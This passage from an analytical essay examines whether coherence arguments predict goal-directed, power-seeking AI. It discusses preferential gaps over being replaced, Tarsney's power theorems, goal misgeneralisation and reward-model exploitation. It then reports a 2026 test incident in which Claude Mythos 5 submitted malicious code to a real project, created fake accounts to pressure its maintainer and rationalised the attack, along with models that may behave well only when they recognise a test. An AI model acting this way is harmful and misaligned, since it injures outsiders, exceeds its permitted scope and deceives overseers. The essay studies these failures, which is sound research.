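Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley gives the example of a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who does neither. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still prefer neither option, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can describe their preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar.

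The standard argument against such gaps is that a trader could exploit them. Suppose an agent swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Neither swap went against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the trades and its own later choices.

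In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. A defender of that view can object that the agent is letting a past offer influence its choice, when only the options still available should matter. But Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do, and a system could follow the policy whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

A better objection is that the policy gradually closes the gaps. Once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar, it treats the album as better than the egg alone, and after enough refusals it might look like an expected-utility maximiser. But that could take a very long time, and until then the two kinds of agent behave differently. For example, an agent with a gap between being replaced and continuing to run would have no reason to give up something small to avoid replacement. An expected-utility maximiser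 would do so unless it was indifferent or preferred to be replaced.

### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace defends a more modest claim, that inconsistency creates some pressure towards goal-directedness. Grace accepts that a utility function can fit any behaviour, but points out that a system can look consistent from outside while its internal preferences conflict. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars stay parked, but we would expect the second couple to drive off once they resolve their argument.

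In another of Grace's examples, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant may simply like that series of purchases. But if it values both saving money and gym access but weighs them differently each time, the assistant, its owner and its developer all have a reason to correct the inconsistency.

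Grace expects such corrections to produce a similar system that wastes less. A system that wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades, as Shah's construction requires. And a system that wastes less usually pursues a goal more effectively.

Pressure to become consistent works on a self-correcting system only under four conditions, according to AI Impacts. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, respond to the loss by becoming more consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. Grace notes that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently between gambles, so the pressure may be weak.

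Larger language models give more consistent answers about their preferences, as Grace would predict. But the preferences they state often fail to predict their behaviour in other settings, so the added consistency may reflect how models answer questionnaires more than it reflects their goals.

### When an unknown goal makes power useful

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a careful version of the fourth step. In the model, an agent moves through a branching series of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goal, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. No outcome is more likely than another to have a high utility, no range of utility functions is ruled out, and the chance that the agent values every outcome equally is zero. The agent's power is the range of lotteries over outcomes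 that it can bring about from its current point in the series.

Suppose a robot can go through a door to a room where it can choose outcome A, B or C, or through another door to a room that offers only A or B. One time in three, C is its favourite and it takes the first door. Otherwise the two rooms are equally good and it picks a door at random. The probability that it takes the first door is therefore:

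1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely to choose a position that offers everything another position does and something more. If the position offers a wider range of lotteries in every direction, as one with more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even take some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because an agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, while one that survives can at least get the same result by doing nothing.

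Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then we often can't work out which option a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0 gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0 gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on how its utilities are distributed. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

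Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, avoids this problem because no expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The fourth step therefore predicts most about an AI that has a good chance of taking control of almost everything, and much less about one with many strong rivals, because seeking power would be risky for that AI and might make it lose other things it wants.

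These results assume that the agent maximises expected utility, and Tarsney doubts that coherence arguments show that advanced AI will do so. They also assume that the agent cares only about final outcomes. A robot with a strong enough aversion to the first door would take the second whatever was behind it. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still tend to seek power in general. But we know that developers train real AI systems for particular purposes, and Tarsney doesn't claim that these systems' goals will be anything like random.

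### Two goals with the same reward

We can learn something about a system's goal from the reward used to train it, but we can't use that reward to distinguish between goals that would have earned the same score. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels, so getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles.

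Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, because the two goals earned different rewards in those levels. It is less clear that the original agent had the goal of reaching the end. It might only have had a habit of running right, like the robot that follows the left wall. Testing the agent on levels that end on the left would help settle this.

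In a more recent example, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit particular supposed flaws in reward models. It learned a more general aim than the examples required, though exploiting only those flaws would have earned the same reward. The game agent, by contrast, learned something cruder than its developers intended. We could not have predicted from the reward alone whether a system would learn a broader aim or a cruder one.

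### Do errors reveal a goal?

A system with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models fail like this or whether their failures are just a mess. They had models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. Suppose a robot should stop at a line, but stops 1 metre past it on half its runs and 5 metres past it on the other half. On average it stops 3 metres too late, so the squared bias is 9. Each run is 2 metres from that average, so the variance is 4. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error the "error-incoherence", which here is 4 ÷ 13, or about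 0.31. (For multiple-choice questions they used an equivalent formula for probabilities, and for programming they looked at which automated tests the code passed.)

The researchers tested three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to disconnection. On all of these, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Among answers to the same question, the longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones but more incoherent, so the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

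Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget usually reduced incoherence slightly, and averaging several answers reduced it further.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues built a known goal into the training data. They trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. They expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

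The measurements don't fully support this conclusion about goals. One reason is that error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes steadier. If squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and variance falls from 40 to 20, the model has improved on both, but its error-incoherence has risen from 0.40 to 0.67.

An agent with a consistent goal can also give inconsistent answers. A student who wants to pass an exam may guess differently each time on a question that is too hard. A burglar who wants the silver may try a different window every night. An observer who recorded only the windows would find a lot of variance, and would have to record what the burglar took to discover the goal.

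The choice of tasks also matters. Hägele and colleagues picked tasks that had clear correct answers and where they believed training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink. For example, if an agent ran past the coin to the end of every level, its error would be almost entirely bias.

The study is better evidence about the first step. If greater capability reliably removed wasteful inconsistency, variance should not make up a constant or growing share of the errors on hard questions as models get larger. Whether the models have goals is a separate question. Answering it requires changing something that is relevant to one goal but not to another.

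### The July 2026 incident

Researchers had a chance to do this after a security test went wrong. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

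The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and that AISI acknowledged its test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It might have mistaken a real person for a simulated one and meant no harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 continued the task from a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that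 the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

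If the model had a fixed goal of completing the task without harming real people, and had misjudged who was real, it should have attacked less often as evidence mounted that the people were real. The replays are strong evidence against this account. The model could have believed one thing while answering questions and another while working, but without independent evidence for this, the belief is a free parameter added to make the description fit.

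The behavior fits better with a fixed goal of completing the task regardless of harm. That goal predicts that evidence of harm will make no difference to what the model does. It is also consistent with the model's answers, because a system can classify an action as harmful without giving the harm any weight when it chooses. It explains why the instruction not to attack usually worked, if that instruction changed what counted as completing the task.

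This account explains the model's reasoning less well. Mythos 5 often argued, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. If the file is equally likely either way, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one, so the model's probability should not change. A system that didn't care about harm would not need such arguments, unless it had learned to produce them for whoever reads its reasoning.

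Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", partly because every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Random mistakes would probably favour both conclusions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the maintainer was in fact real, and a model arguing for a true conclusion has less need of bad arguments. But Mythos 5 also used more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic had already found a similar bias in other incidents, in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration then connected it to the open internet.

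Instead of having a fixed goal, the model may have priorities that depend on the context. It may give harm a lot of weight when asked about it, and much less during a long, difficult task. That would produce the gap between its answers and its actions. Abels and colleagues found a similar gap in models that shared money in questionnaires but kept it in games. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over less well to long tasks than to direct questions. They also suspect that training favoured completing tasks, though they call their evidence for this indirect.

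I would not count the gap as a successful prediction of the context-dependent account, because that account would have fit equally well if the model had criticized itself in interviews and behaved well at work.

 To predict anything, the account has to specify beforehand which contexts reduce the weight on harm.

Other models behaved similarly. In the replays, six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models in them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or less. When Mythos 5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus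 5 and several others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

Anthropic's newer models attacked rarely or never, but they were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had better priorities or were just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point. If the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test, their good behaviour depends on context too.

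The replays have their own weakness, because they put no real person at risk, whereas Mythos 5 targeted a real person in July. A model that guessed that a replay was not real would have been right to think that an attack would hurt nobody. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason, but they judged that such suspicions had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5.

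The incident gives only limited support to the argument from rationality to power. Mythos 5 created fake accounts because they were useful, as the fourth step predicts. But a model can do serious harm while pursuing a temporary aim that someone else gave it, and this task would have been over once Mythos 5 had the data. Its behaviour therefore doesn't require a goal that lasts from one task to the next.

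Further experiments could distinguish between the two remaining accounts. Researchers could give Mythos 5 a short, simple task that it can complete only by taking one harmful step. If it disregards harm in every setting, it should take the step. If it gives harm less weight only during long, difficult tasks, it should refuse. Researchers could also ask about the maintainer halfway through the long task, then let the model continue with its answer still in context. A model that disregards harm should continue the attack, while one whose priorities depend on context might stop.
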